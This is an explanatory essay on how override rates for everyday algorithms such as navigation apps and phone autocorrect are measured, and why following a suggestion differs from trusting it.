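# Why people rarely override algorithmic suggestions, and what their overrides show about trust

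## What an override is and how to count it

Much everyday software suggests small decisions to its users. A route planner picks the roads to work, a phone keyboard corrects a misspelt word, a streaming service queues the next film, and an AI assistant drafts a reply or asks permission to run a command. The user can usually choose something else. Engineers and psychologists studied how people respond to such suggestions in cockpits and factory control rooms well before the smartphone.

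The override rate for an everyday algorithm depends on what the analyst counts as an override. One driver on one set of roads can have a rate of 2% or 33%. People also go along with algorithms for many reasons besides trust. The common view that people nearly always follow these algorithms, and therefore trust them, needs checking on both points.

A suggestion is any route, word, item, answer or action that a system proposes to a person who could choose otherwise. An override is a deliberate choice to do something other than what the system suggested or has already done. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of suggestions that the person could have overridden. The rate is meaningful only if the analyst states the unit, because a driver who overrides two of every hundred turns is very different from one who overrides two of every hundred trips.

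### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a suggestion, whatever the reason, whereas trust is an attitude. Researchers still cite Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) for this distinction. It defines trust as the attitude that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and has something to lose.

They treat trust as part of a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review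 of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may also have to rely on a system they trust little.

Lee and See hold that trust is a consideration only when a person depends on the system for something that bears on their goals, and so has something to lose. Someone who lets a streaming service start the next episode risks half an hour. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, one of Lee and See's examples, failed to step in while a faulty navigation system took the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. An override log would record both cases the same way, as a system action that nobody overrode.

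Some researchers do not distinguish trust from reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe a line of work that treats acting on advice as "demonstrated trust", which can be measured directly from behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, argues instead that if trust is an attitude, questionnaires capture it better than behaviour does, and that studies using one word for both measures are hard to compare. The second position looks stronger for everyday software, where effort, habit and low stakes can greatly affect whether people follow a suggestion, however much they trust it.

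### Four acts that look alike

Suppose a phone changes a surname into a common noun and the writer changes it back. The phone applied its suggestion by default, meaning the suggestion takes effect unless the person undoes it. Changing the word back is a clear override, and it leaves a trace because the writer had to act.

By contrast, a word suggested in the bar above a phone's keyboard takes effect only if the writer accepts it. A writer who keeps typing may have read the word and rejected it, or may never have looked at the bar. Only a writer who saw the word and chose another has overridden the suggestion, but the keyboard's log is the same in both cases.

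Inattention therefore pushes the figures for these two features in opposite directions. A person who ignores the phone keeps every autocorrection and takes nothing from the suggestion bar, so a naive count would show complete acceptance of one feature and complete rejection of the other, though neither result reflects trust. Navigation is a mixed case. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, point out that Waze starts its guidance at once and leaves the driver to look up alternatives. The route as a whole therefore applies by default, but each turn happens only if the driver makes it.

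People also depart from suggestions by mistake or because they have to. Samson and Sumi recorded the trips of 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, and found that most departures from the suggested route were deliberate, but some were missed turns. One driver, told to turn right in 100 metres, came to four corners close together and picked the wrong one. Other drivers had to go another way because of blocked roads or gated estates missing from the app's data. Missed turns and forced detours do not count as overrides, because the drivers were not choosing their own judgment over the app's.

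Switching the system off stops all later suggestions without rejecting any particular one. Those suggestions are then missing from both the count of overrides and the count of suggestions that could have been overridden. An override rate therefore doesn't show that someone switched the system off, even though doing so may be the plainest sign of distrust a person can give.

European law distinguishes several of these acts. The human-oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without adequate checking, even against available evidence. Researchers also describe a contrary tendency, algorithm aversion,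 in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

### The unit

Counting begins with a choice of unit, such as the turn, the trip, the word or the session. Take a driver who obeys 98% of navigation instructions, on trips of 20 instructions each, and suppose that each decision is independent of the others. The chance of completing a whole trip exactly as suggested is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

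0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So the driver leaves the suggested route on about one trip in three. Over ten working days with two trips a day, the driver receives 400 instructions and has about a 0.03% chance of following all of them.

| Unit | What counts as an override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Disobeying that instruction | 2% |
| Trip | Disobeying at least one of 20 | 33% |
| Driver, over ten working days | Disobeying at least one of 400 | over 99.9% |

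The behaviour is the same in every row, so a newspaper could accurately report either that drivers follow 98% of instructions or that almost every driver overrides the app at least once within two weeks.

Trip length matters for the same reason. The driver completes 82% of 10-instruction trips as suggested, but only 45% of 40-instruction trips. Lee, Son and colleagues (2010), in *The Analysis of Drivers' Compliance Rate in Car Navigation Systems*, found higher compliance in Seoul on trips under 10 kilometres than on longer ones, and attributed this to geography, such as the choice of bridge over the Han River. They do not state what they counted, but if they counted whole trips, longer trips would show lower compliance even with drivers equally likely to follow each instruction.

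Assuming that overrides are independent is convenient but probably wrong. A 2% override rate over 20 instructions means an average of 0.4 overrides per trip. If the driver never overrides more than once on a trip, 60% of trips run as suggested. If the driver ignores the app completely on one trip in fifty and obeys it on the rest, 98% do. Real departures seem to cluster. Samson and Sumi counted 153 departures over 65 trips. If these were scattered at random, about six trips would have had none, but twelve did. Part of the reason is that one decision can produce several departures. A driver who chooses a familiar road stays on it while the app, which is built to treat the departure as a missed turn, keeps suggesting ways back.

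Companies use other units. According to fnnews (2026), the Korean firm Kakao Mobility uses a "route compliance rate" for each road, based on whether drivers guided onto that road drove on it. That suits a firm looking for bad roads, but an outsider can learn little from it about how often any one person overrides. Lee and colleagues also report a "route deviation rate", the distance driven divided by the distance suggested. A driver who ignores every instruction but takes a different route of equal length scores 1.00, the same as a driver who follows every instruction.

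### The denominator

The override rate also depends on which suggestions are in the denominator. Using all of them is easiest because a log usually records them all, but many go unnoticed. One of Samson and Sumi's drivers kept Waze running on the way to work for the traffic updates but drove her regular route. Another left it on hoping it would learn his usual route. Every instruction these drivers ignored would look like an override in the log, although they weren't using the app for directions. Counting only the suggestions people saw would be better, but that requires a camera, an eye tracker or an experiment that makes people read them.

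A stricter denominator includes only suggestions that differ from the counterfactual choice, meaning what the person would have chosen without a suggestion. If an app suggests the road a driver was going to take anyway, the driver's compliance isn't evidence that the app influenced them.

Experiments can distinguish following advice from already agreeing with it by asking for an answer before showing the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had crowd workers in Japan make 50 predictions each about one of three questions: whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read an AI's prediction and its reasons, passed a check that they had read them, and gave a final answer. With a single AI adviser, 80% to 86% of final answers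 matched the advice. When the first answer differed from the advice, people switched to the AI's answer only 33% to 54% of the time. These figures are consistent if first answers differed from the advice in about 30% of cases.

| Task in Tsuchiya and Baba | Overrides as a share of all suggestions | Overrides as a share of suggestions that differed from the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 14% | 46% |
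| Reoffending | 20% | 67% |
| Dating | 18% | 57% |

People look compliant on the left, but on the right they kept their own answer about half the time or more. Raees and Papangelis name the two usual measures, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, and warn that people may agree with the AI simply because they would have made the same decision without it.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between decision aids. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compares aids built to judge much as people do with aids built to judge differently. The dissimilar aids influenced people's answers more overall, but the human-like aids influenced them more in cases where people had initially disagreed with the aid.

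Asking for a first answer has a drawback, though. A participant who has just committed to an answer may hold on to it more firmly than a driver who glances at a phone at a junction with no settled plan. The experimental figure is an estimate of what people would have done without the suggestion, and no such estimate exists for most everyday software.

Ordinary logs also don't separate changes in people from changes in the suggestions. Kakao Mobility (2025) announced that compliance with its new routes rose by 6.65 percentage points after it began to adjust its guidance to drivers' past behaviour. This useful improvement came from moving the suggestions closer to what drivers already do. If a system perfectly predicted the route each driver would have chosen anyway, its override rate would be zero even though it changed no one's route.

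### Where the figures come from, and from whom

Logs record large numbers of actions precisely, but they don't record intentions. Samson and Sumi note that earlier studies of GPS tracks found drivers straying from the best route but had no record of whether those drivers had been following guidance. In their own study, they filmed both the road and the driver, recorded the phone's screen, and held interviews of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips of each departure from the route. This let them distinguish missed turns from deliberate departures. The trade-off was a sample of only 17 people, all of whom knew they were being filmed.

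Self-reports are easy to collect but often wrong. Lo, Green and Franzblau (2011), in *Where Do People Drive?*, surveyed thirty typical drivers and eleven car experts about their navigation systems. In the survey, picking a destination from the history list was a common method, at 30% for the typical drivers, but data from the navigation systems put it below 1%. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their phone screen time fell within 5% of the logged figure.

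How far back people are asked to look may affect the accuracy of their reports. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a study of 495 adolescents, estimates of social media use over the past year averaged 1.44 hours, while tracked use averaged 1.64. When the researchers asked again after the tracking period, the average estimate was 1.63. Matching averages can hide large individual errors, but asking about this week's overrides will probably produce more accurate answers than asking about overrides in general.

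All three sources have a selection problem, because only people who turned a system on can override it. If eight of ten drivers override 1% of instructions and the other two, who dislike the app, override 20%, the average is 4.8%. If those two stop using the app, the average falls to 1%, and drivers appear to have come to trust it. Something like this may happen in practice. *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, which draws on a trial of in-car guidance in Berlin, reports that participants used the equipment less over time and had a low opinion of its routes for regular journeys.

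Who chooses to use a system also depends on how much it does by itself. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use for a set of imagined tasks. Participants chose none of the three 12% of the time when the task was to consult an adviser, and 38% of the time when it was to let one act on their behalf. If real users behave likewise, the override logs of AI agents come from people who are more willing to use AI than those in the logs of AI advisers.

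An overall override rate also combines right and wrong suggestions. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that a person overrides, and the false override rate is the share of right suggestions they override. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, reports separately how often people followed right advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. On some trials, a more detailed display made people override both right and wrong advice less often.

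### A checklist for published rates

- Does the figure describe behaviour? *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two decision-support interfaces for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", an intention to rely on the interface.
- Does the system apply the suggestion by default or offer it? Doing nothing means following in one case and not following in the other.
- What is the unit, and how many suggestions does one unit contain?
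- Which suggestions are in the denominator: all of them, those that people saw, or those that differed from what they would have done anyway?
- Did the researchers take out missed turns, blocked roads and similar accidents, and how could they tell?
- Who had already switched the system off, and on what occasions do the others turn it on?
- Did the suggestions themselves change between the two dates or groups under comparison?
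- How often was the system wrong? An override rate of 5% could belong to someone who catches every error or to someone who catches none.

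## How often drivers leave the suggested route

Estimates of how often drivers leave a suggested route range from about one trip in six, when researchers ask drivers, to four in five, when they film them. Studies based on logs or GPS traces put it at roughly 30% to 50%. None of these studies used driving data from after 2019, and they don't all count the same thing.

### How an app picks a route

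A navigation app represents the road network as links, each a stretch of road between two junctions. It gives every link a score, which is mainly the time needed to drive it at the current speed of traffic, and searches for the route with the lowest total. Tmap, the Korean service that Lee and colleagues studied, does this with A*, a search method from 1968. A* repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total, which is the score so far plus an estimate for the rest of the trip.

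Time is not the only cost. Lee and colleagues work through a choice at Seoul's Namsan tunnel, which charges a toll. The tunnel route takes about 205 seconds in the tunnel and 200 on local roads, while the detour takes 1,604 seconds, all on local roads. Tmap multiplies these times by a weight for the type of road, 1.4 for the tunnel and 1.55 for local roads. It then adds points for distance (252 and 481) and, on the tunnel route only, 60 points for the entrance and exit and another 840 that apparently stand for the toll:

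Tunnel: 205 × 1.4 + 200 × 1.55 + 252 + 60 + 840 ≈ 1,750

Detour: 1,604 × 1.55 + 481 ≈ 2,967

Tmap therefore recommends the tunnel. But the company chose the weights, and drivers may weigh the same factors differently. If the toll counted for more than about 2,060 points, the detour would have the lower total score. A driver who takes the detour may accept the app's traffic estimates but mind the toll more than the company assumed.

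When a driver turns off the route, the app calculates a new one from the car's current position, and the driver may leave that one too. On two of the trips that Samson and Sumi recorded, the driver left the suggested route 14 or 15 times.

### The Seoul logs

Lee and colleagues had the largest sample, about 26,000 Tmap route requests in the Seoul area on a Wednesday and a Sunday in December 2009. They compared the routes Tmap suggested with the routes people drove.

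| Compliance rate | All trips | Under 10 km | 10 to 30 km | Over 30 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, peak | 68% | 76% | 65% | 65% |
| Weekday, off peak | 73% | 79% | 68% | 70% |
| Weekend | 69% | 75% | 65% | 68% |

If these are shares of whole trips, drivers left the route on 27% to 32% of them. With 20 independent instructions per trip, as in the earlier example, they would have followed about 98% of instructions. Lee and colleagues think compliance was lower at peak times because commuters are more sensitive to congestion and traffic lights. They may be right, but one bad accident could also have produced a five-point difference on a single weekday.

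The paper's "route deviation rate" of 6% to 22% on weekdays comes from the ratio of distances described earlier and is not a share of trips. The ratio averaged 1.08 on weekdays, so drivers covered 8% more distance than the app proposed. The published range is this average minus and plus one standard deviation of 0.14, which gives 0.94 to 1.22. The "6%" therefore describes a drive 6% shorter than the suggested route, and the "22%" a drive 22% longer.

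### Smaller studies on the road

Yu, Bao and colleagues, in *Modeling Drivers' Route Choices and Route Compliance*, gave drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, a phone with a purpose-built navigation app. For each trip, the app offered up to three routes: the most fuel-efficient, the fastest, and a compromise between the two. The driver picked one, and the app gave directions. Over 737 trips by 39 drivers, the average driver followed the chosen route all the way 56.7% of the time.

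That is a low figure for routes the drivers had just picked themselves, even considering that the app offered only one route on 36% of trips. The scoring was strict. A single departure on any street or highway counted as not following the route, although the researchers ignored small detours in car parks and housing developments at either end of the trip. Some departures would also happen without an app. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 20% of participants did not keep to their planned routes.

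The design of the experiment probably lowered compliance too. Participants received $100 and were expected to record at least 20 trips in two weeks, and they described more than half of their trips as routine. Many people would not turn on navigation for a routine trip. *The use of navigation systems in naturalistic driving* (2016) describes 21 regular satnav users in the Netherlands who spent about a month driving cars fitted with cameras and a satnav. They switched the satnav on for 300 of 1,306 trips, or 23%. They used it on about 38% of the trips they made only once and 12% of those they repeated.

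Compliance rates from ordinary use therefore mostly describe trips on which people wanted help. Suppose the Dutch drivers followed the satnav all the way on 70% of the trips when it was on. They would have driven a suggested route from start to finish on only 16% of all their trips.

*Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* (Djukic, Wilmink and colleagues, 2016) analysed a field trial in Amsterdam of Superroute, an app that gave travellers personal route advice in real time. It found that around 50% of the travellers were "willing to comply" in various situations, and that preferred routes and habits reduced compliance. A willing traveller might follow the advice every time or only occasionally, so the share of trips on which travellers followed it may not be 50%.

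Samson and Sumi's drivers complied least. On 28 of the 65 trips, the driver started on a regular route instead of a recommended one. Only 12 trips (18%) had no departure from the suggested route, but the count of departures includes searches for parking, many of which the Ann Arbor researchers would have ignored.

### What drivers report

Guin, Hadi and colleagues (2021) surveyed drivers in Atlanta for *The Impact of Smartphone Applications on Trip Routing*. Interviewers approached people at public events in 2018 and collected 237 usable responses from adults who drove regularly and mostly navigated by phone. Among those who used navigation apps, a quarter said they followed the suggested route on every trip, 46% on 80 to 99% of trips, 16% on 60 to 79%, and 12% less often.

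The average respondent claimed to follow the app on about 83% of trips, calculated from the midpoint of each band. That is 10 to 15 points above the Seoul logs. The cities and samples differ, and the Atlanta respondents were unusually well educated, with 83% holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 44% of the area's population. Memory probably contributes to the gap too. Someone who follows Waze across town but ignores it for the last three streets may well remember following it, while a strict log would record a departure.

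Some respondents may also have wanted to look good. They said navigation apps made other drivers faster and less alert on neighbourhood streets, but they did not report the same changes in themselves. Guin and colleagues tried to compare respondents' answers with their Google location histories. Only 27 people supplied usable data, and a location history shows where a phone went but not which route an app suggested.

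In another part of the STRIDE project, researchers at Florida International University surveyed drivers about leaving a Florida freeway when an incident caused delays. They also used road sensors to estimate how many vehicles actually left, by comparing traffic during incidents with traffic on similar days without one. *Impact of Smartphone Applications on Trip Routing and Congestion Management* (Guin, 2020) reports diversion of up to 40% in the survey but 4% to 22% in the sensor data, depending on how long the incident lasted, when it happened and how many lanes it blocked. *Assessing the Impacts of Real-Time GPS Navigation Applications on Trip Routing* (2024), which covers commuters in Broward County, Florida, reports 20% to 39% from its survey and 1% to 20% for actual diversion. These figures are so close to the earlier ones that the two papers may share data, so they should not count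 as separate confirmations.

Exaggeration probably explains only part of this gap. The sensors counted every vehicle, including those whose drivers had no app. Traffic lights at the exits also limited how many cars could leave the freeway, so some drivers who wanted to divert may have been unable to. Still, apps often recommend diversions around serious incidents, so these results suggest that people overstate how readily they follow them.

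### The lack of newer figures

No log study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a newer general rate. Kakao Mobility announced in 2025 that compliance had risen for its new routes, but a rise at one company doesn't show how often drivers in general follow suggestions. The older studies are also a poor guide to delivery and ride-hailing drivers, who may know the streets better and may have to justify their route to a company or a passenger. Samson and Sumi excluded people who drive for a living.

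*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management* (2025) describes full compliance as an assumption "rarely met in practice". In *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) model an evacuation in which a planner recommends routes, watches which roads people take and updates an estimate of how likely they are to comply, rather than assuming a fixed rate. The planner learns about compliance only from recommendations that differ from the route travellers would take by default.

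### Where drivers leave the route

Lee and colleagues also located 478 departures in GPS traces. These must be a small part of the total, since a 30% departure rate on 26,000 trips would give nearly 8,000 trips with at least one. More than half of the 478 came in the middle 80% of the trip's distance. Per mile, however, weekday departures were about four times as frequent in the first tenth of the trip as in the middle. Weekend departures were most frequent in the last tenth, at nearly three times the rate in the middle, though that figure is based on only 21 departures.

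Drivers left the suggested route for different reasons at the start and end of a trip. On weekdays, they knew the streets around their starting point and often overrode Tmap by joining the main road at a different place from the one it suggested. At the weekend, many were going somewhere unfamiliar, and the traces showed them missing expressway exits or going to the wrong place near a landmark, which are mistakes rather than overrides.

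It is less clear which drivers leave the route most often. In Ann Arbor, age, gender and trip purpose did not predict whether drivers followed the route. Drivers with three or more members of their household in the car were more likely to follow it, and Yu and colleagues suggest that they drive more carefully. But there were only about 14 such trips, under 2% of the total, so the difference could easily be chance.

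### Why they leave it

Samson and Sumi's interviews give the fullest account of drivers' reasons. Drivers gave more than one reason for about half of the departures. In 94% of cases, at least one reason fell under "practicality and sensibility", a broad category that includes tolls, winding detours and routes that seemed to go the wrong way. Drivers were reacting to road conditions in 34% of cases, and in 27% they thought a recommended road was unsuitable for driving.

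Many of the reasons involved things the app had no data on or did not take into account. One man turned off early because he knew that the next big junction had a slow traffic light. Another skipped a tolled expressway because traffic was still light and a free road ran beside it. He could have set the app to avoid tolls, but he didn't see how light the traffic was until he was driving up to the turn. A driver in Japan refused to take a narrow shortcut that he considered dangerous if anyone was walking there in the dark. One woman sometimes ignores the app because she feels "incapacitated" without it and does not want to depend on it.

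Distrust is a common reason for leaving the suggested route, but not the main one. When Guin and colleagues asked people in Atlanta their main reason for not following a suggested route, 42% said they preferred their usual one and 33% said they did not trust the app's route. Another 13% found the app's route too complicated, and 8% thought it saved too little time. Even people who distrust a route may trust the app in general. One driver in Samson and Sumi's study usually follows Waze's recommendations but avoids one small road because Waze has repeatedly sent him there and he has got stuck.

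The Atlanta survey also asked how much time a new route would have to save before people accepted it.

| Saving required | Share of respondents | Share who would accept by this point |
|---|---|---|
| None (always accept) | 14% | 14% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 12% | 26% |
| 3 to 5 minutes | 36% | 62% |
| 6 to 10 minutes | 27% | 89% |
| 11 minutes or more | 11% | 100% |

Sixty-two percent of drivers would change route to save five minutes, and the other 38% would want to save more. About three-quarters would turn down a saving of two minutes. These findings are usually summarized as drivers needing to save three to five minutes. Samson and Sumi, however, saw apps, especially Waze, reroute drivers for very small gains. One driver in their study wanted to save at least ten minutes before he would give up a familiar route. Most of the Broward County commuters said they would consider rerouting when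 an hour's trip had a delay of 15 to 30 minutes, but that figure is the delay on the current road, not the time another road would save.

Drivers may be right to ignore small savings. Samson and Sumi compared actual travel times with the app's estimates for the recommended routes. The 25 trips on which drivers left the route once took only eight seconds longer than estimated on average, although individual trips varied by many minutes. The eight trips on which drivers left the route most often took nearly 15 minutes longer, but heavy traffic may have both delayed the drivers and led them to leave the route. None of the drivers thought leaving the route had made the trip longer.

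Habit seems to have a strong effect of its own. In *How Vehicle Connectivity Based Eco-Routing Choices Will Impact on Driver Decision-Making*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2022) looked again at the Ann Arbor drivers, who were already in a study that recorded their everyday driving. The researchers could therefore compare each driver's route with the app to that driver's routes between the same two places, at similar times of day, before and after using it. Drivers with an established route tended to keep to it whatever the app recommended. Those without one were significantly more likely to take the fuel-saving route, and some may have kept using it after the trial.

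## How often people undo autocorrect and use word suggestions

In one study that tracked both autocorrect and the suggestion bar on phone keyboards, people reversed or rewrote about 4.5% of autocorrections and took about 11% of their words from the bar. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the keyboard applies autocorrections by default but inserts a word from the bar only when someone chooses it.

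### How a keyboard decides to change a word

*Proofread* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Google's keyboard Gboard, cites an error rate of 8% to 9% per letter for touchscreen typing when no software interprets the taps. If errors are independent, more than a third of five-letter words would contain at least one.

The keyboard treats taps as evidence of what the writer meant. *The Machine Intelligence Behind Gboard* (Beaufays and Riley, 2017) describes two models. A spatial model uses where the finger landed to estimate which keys the writer was aiming for, and a language model estimates how likely each word is after the words before it. The software then searches for the word with the best combined score.

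Sivek and Riley (2022), in *Spatial model personalization in Gboard*, explain how Gboard penalizes inaccurate taps when it scores a candidate word. For each letter, Gboard measures how far the tap landed from the centre of that letter's key, in key widths and heights, adjusted for where the person tends to hit it. The penalty is the square of this distance divided by 2σ², where σ sets how much inaccuracy to expect. For US English in the United States, they chose σ = 0.5, which makes the penalty twice the squared distance, up to a cap.

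Suppose someone typing "the" hits the g key, 0.4 key widths from its centre and 0.6 from the centre of the h. The other two taps count equally for both candidates, so only the middle one matters:

Penalty for "tge": 2 × 0.4² = 0.32

Penalty for "the": 2 × 0.6² = 0.72

Based on the taps alone, "tge" scores 0.40 higher than "the". The scores are natural logarithms, so if the language model rates "the" as 1,000 times more likely, the score for "the" rises by 6.9. That puts "the" well ahead, and the keyboard replaces "tge" with "the" when the writer presses the space bar.

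The same rule can wrongly change a word that the writer typed perfectly. If someone types the name "Cate" with every tap in the centre of its key, the word "care" gets a penalty of 2 because r is one key width from t. Since e² is about 7.4, the rule replaces "Cate" with "care" if the language model assigns "care" more than 7.4 times the probability of "Cate". At the time of the trials, Gboard decided this way in most languages, with some extra rules that could block a change.

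Gboard also reassigns some taps near the border between two keys. The writer normally sees only the resulting letter and can't tell whether Gboard reassigned the tap, so they can't knowingly accept or override the change. These reassignments are suggestions in a sense, but counting them would make the override rate tiny.

### How often people reverse a correction

To know whether an autocorrection is wrong, a researcher has to know what the writer meant. For *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) gave people set phrases to copy, so that the intended text was known. They recruited 170 people online, who each used their own Android phone to copy 30 short phrases from real work emails. Participants switched off their usual autocorrect and suggestions, and the study's web page supplied imitations that recorded every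 change. The analysis covers the 150 people who followed the instructions.

The imitation autocorrect changed 1,238 words. It was right 93% of the time and wrong 7% of the time, or in about 87 cases.

| What people did about a wrong autocorrection | Share |
|---|---|
| Left it in place | 36% |
| Undid it at once by backspacing | 30% |
| Fixed it straight away by other edits | 12% |
| Fixed it after typing at least one more word | 14% |
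| Fixed it while checking the finished phrase | 8% |

People therefore undid 64% of the wrong corrections (the catch rate). Since 7% of all corrections were wrong, the override rate was about 4.5%. This assumes that nobody undid a right correction, because the paper doesn't give a false override rate.

So out of every 1,000 autocorrections, 930 were right, 45 were wrong and fixed, and 25 were wrong and stayed in the text. An ordinary log would show 955 accepted. A perfectly careful writer would have accepted 930, and one who never looked at the screen would have accepted all 1,000. Those two acceptance rates are only seven percentage points apart, so we can learn very little from a 95% acceptance rate about how closely people were watching.

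Alharbi and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had missed the remaining errors or hadn't bothered to fix them. Participants had little reason to bother, since they were copying strangers' emails for a dollar. Looking harder would also have achieved little. A wrong autocorrection turned up about once in 52 phrases, and people took an average of 1.25 seconds to check each phrase, or 65 seconds per wrong autocorrection, although the same checks caught other mistakes. People may well be more careful with their own messages. The software also imitated versions of Android that were already slightly out of date in 2020, so 7% is probably not a good estimate for a current phone.

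### What keyboard makers and field studies report

Google can count how often people undo autocorrect in everyday typing. Beaufays and Riley describe using reverted autocorrections as examples of mistakes when training Gboard's spatial model. But Google's papers on Gboard don't appear to give an absolute undo rate.

Two papers report changes in a "words modified ratio", the share of words that people alter after first entering them. Sivek and Riley cut this ratio by 1.88% for British English by adapting the keyboard to each person's taps, and *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (2024) reports improvements of 0.26% to 1.19% from a different change. These are relative figures, so a fall of 1.88% could mean that people went from altering 10 words in every 100 to about 9.8, or from 2 to about 1.96.

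Even the absolute ratio would be a poor substitute for an override rate, because it includes people fixing their own typos or changing their minds about a word. It also leaves out mistakes that the writer missed or chose not to fix.

*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) analysed an online typing test taken by 37,370 volunteers on their own phones. Among those who used any typing aid, autocorrect changed 8% of words. Like the other large academic studies, the paper doesn't report how many of those changes people reversed.

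An earlier field study that logged 30 people's everyday typing for three weeks provides some indirect evidence. Backspaces made up 11% of keystrokes for people who used autocorrect and 6% for those who didn't. Some of the extra backspacing may come from undoing bad corrections. But people who make more typos may also be more likely to leave autocorrect on, and people who expect the software to fix their mistakes may type more carelessly.

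### When autocorrect saves time

In the copying study, fixing a wrong autocorrection took 5.5 seconds on average, about twice the 2.72 seconds that people spent on their other corrections in phrases that needed any. Autocorrect can still save time overall if it is right often enough.

Let *s* be the number of seconds that a right correction saves and *w* the share of corrections that are wrong. If the writer fixes every wrong one, the average saving per correction is:

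(1 − w) × s − w × 5.5

This is positive when *w* is below s / (s + 5.5). Alharbi and colleagues didn't measure *s*, so the values in this table are assumptions.

| Seconds saved by a right correction (assumed) | Autocorrect saves time if the wrong share is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 35% |

With 7% of corrections wrong, autocorrect saves time overall if a right correction saves more than about 0.4 seconds. That seems likely, given how long people took to fix mistakes by hand.

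The formula probably overstates the time lost to wrong corrections. People left more than a third of them unfixed, and many of the others replaced words that needed fixing anyway. For example, one participant who was meant to type "should" typed "sholid", which the software changed to "solid". However, the formula doesn't count the harm from errors that stay in the text, and "solid" could mislead a reader more than an obvious typo would.

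The study found no significant effect of autocorrect on typing speed. (The paper prints a test statistic of 5.15 with a p-value of 0.61, which don't match. The statistic should probably be 0.515, which would fit.) However, the researchers compared phrases that autocorrect changed with phrases it didn't, rather than typing with autocorrect on and off. Autocorrected phrases usually contain a mistake by the writer, and phrases with mistakes that people fixed themselves were significantly slower to type. If people typed autocorrected phrases at normal speed, autocorrect may have saved the time they would have spent fixing those mistakes.

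Palin and colleagues found that people who used only autocorrect typed 43 words a minute, compared with 35 for people who used no typing aids. In a smaller sample chosen to match the US population, the difference was not significant. Faster typists may also be more inclined to use autocorrect, so these results don't establish whether it makes people type faster.

In *Auto-Cucumber*, Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) had 20 students type either without autocorrect or with a version that failed 0%, 10% or 20% of the time. Students whose autocorrect never failed typed fastest. Those with failure rates of 0% or 10% spent less time checking their phrases than those with a 20% failure rate or no autocorrect. The 10% and 20% rates fall on either side of the 15% threshold for a one-second saving, but the experiment is too small to test that threshold, with only about five students per keyboard. In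 pilot runs, participants found failure rates above 25% extremely confusing.

People lose some of autocorrect's potential benefit because they don't fully rely on it. *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed* notes that typists in user studies kept trying to avoid errors even with autocorrect on. A person who types slowly because they doubt the software will fix their mistakes may never undo a correction, so the override rate doesn't measure this kind of distrust.

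### Making corrections easier to notice

Many people put off proofreading while they type. According to Liu and colleagues, fast typists who use Gboard often want to look only at the keys and deal with errors later. People also miss many of their own mistakes. In *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour*, Komninos, Dunlop and colleagues (2018) logged 12 people's messages for 28 days with autocorrect switched off. Typing sessions averaged only 34 keystrokes, yet people left about two words per session that a spell-checker flagged, though some of these were probably names or slang.

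In October 2025, Android Authority's *Google is making it easier to fix Gboard's most annoying auto-correct errors* reported that Gboard had begun to highlight words it had changed. The highlights are visible when the writer finishes a sentence. Tapping one shows the original text, and a second tap restores it. Gboard already let people undo an autocorrection by pressing backspace, but a writer who only wanted to fix the spacing could undo a good correction by accident. A log would record this as an override, even though the writer had no objection to the word.

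Highlighting should help people catch a larger share of wrong corrections, particularly those they would otherwise notice late or never. The override rate could therefore rise even if people trusted autocorrect as much as before and it was wrong just as often. Google's words modified ratio could also rise, making Gboard look worse, because every error that a writer now notices and fixes adds to it. Android Authority gives no figures on how often people use the feature.

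Undoing a wrong autocorrection doesn't always give the person the right word. In only 52% of the wrong corrections in the copying study was the typed text closer to the right word than the autocorrection was. When someone typed "ma" for "am" and got "man", undoing the change would only have restored "ma".

Catching more errors may also improve the software. If Gboard learns from the corrections people revert, it gets no error signal from a wrong correction that nobody reverts.

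### Why people leave the suggestion bar alone

Alharbi and colleagues found that the word a person needed appeared in the suggestion bar 94% of the time, but people picked suggestions for only about 11% of words (0.66 per phrase). If every correct suggestion they didn't pick counted as an override, the override rate would be nearly 90%.

That would be a mistake even if people had read every suggestion. Someone who sees "tomorrow" in the bar and goes on to type "tomorrow" agrees with the software about the word. They have only turned down a way of entering it. (The 94% is also generous, since one of the three slots could show whatever the person had already typed.)

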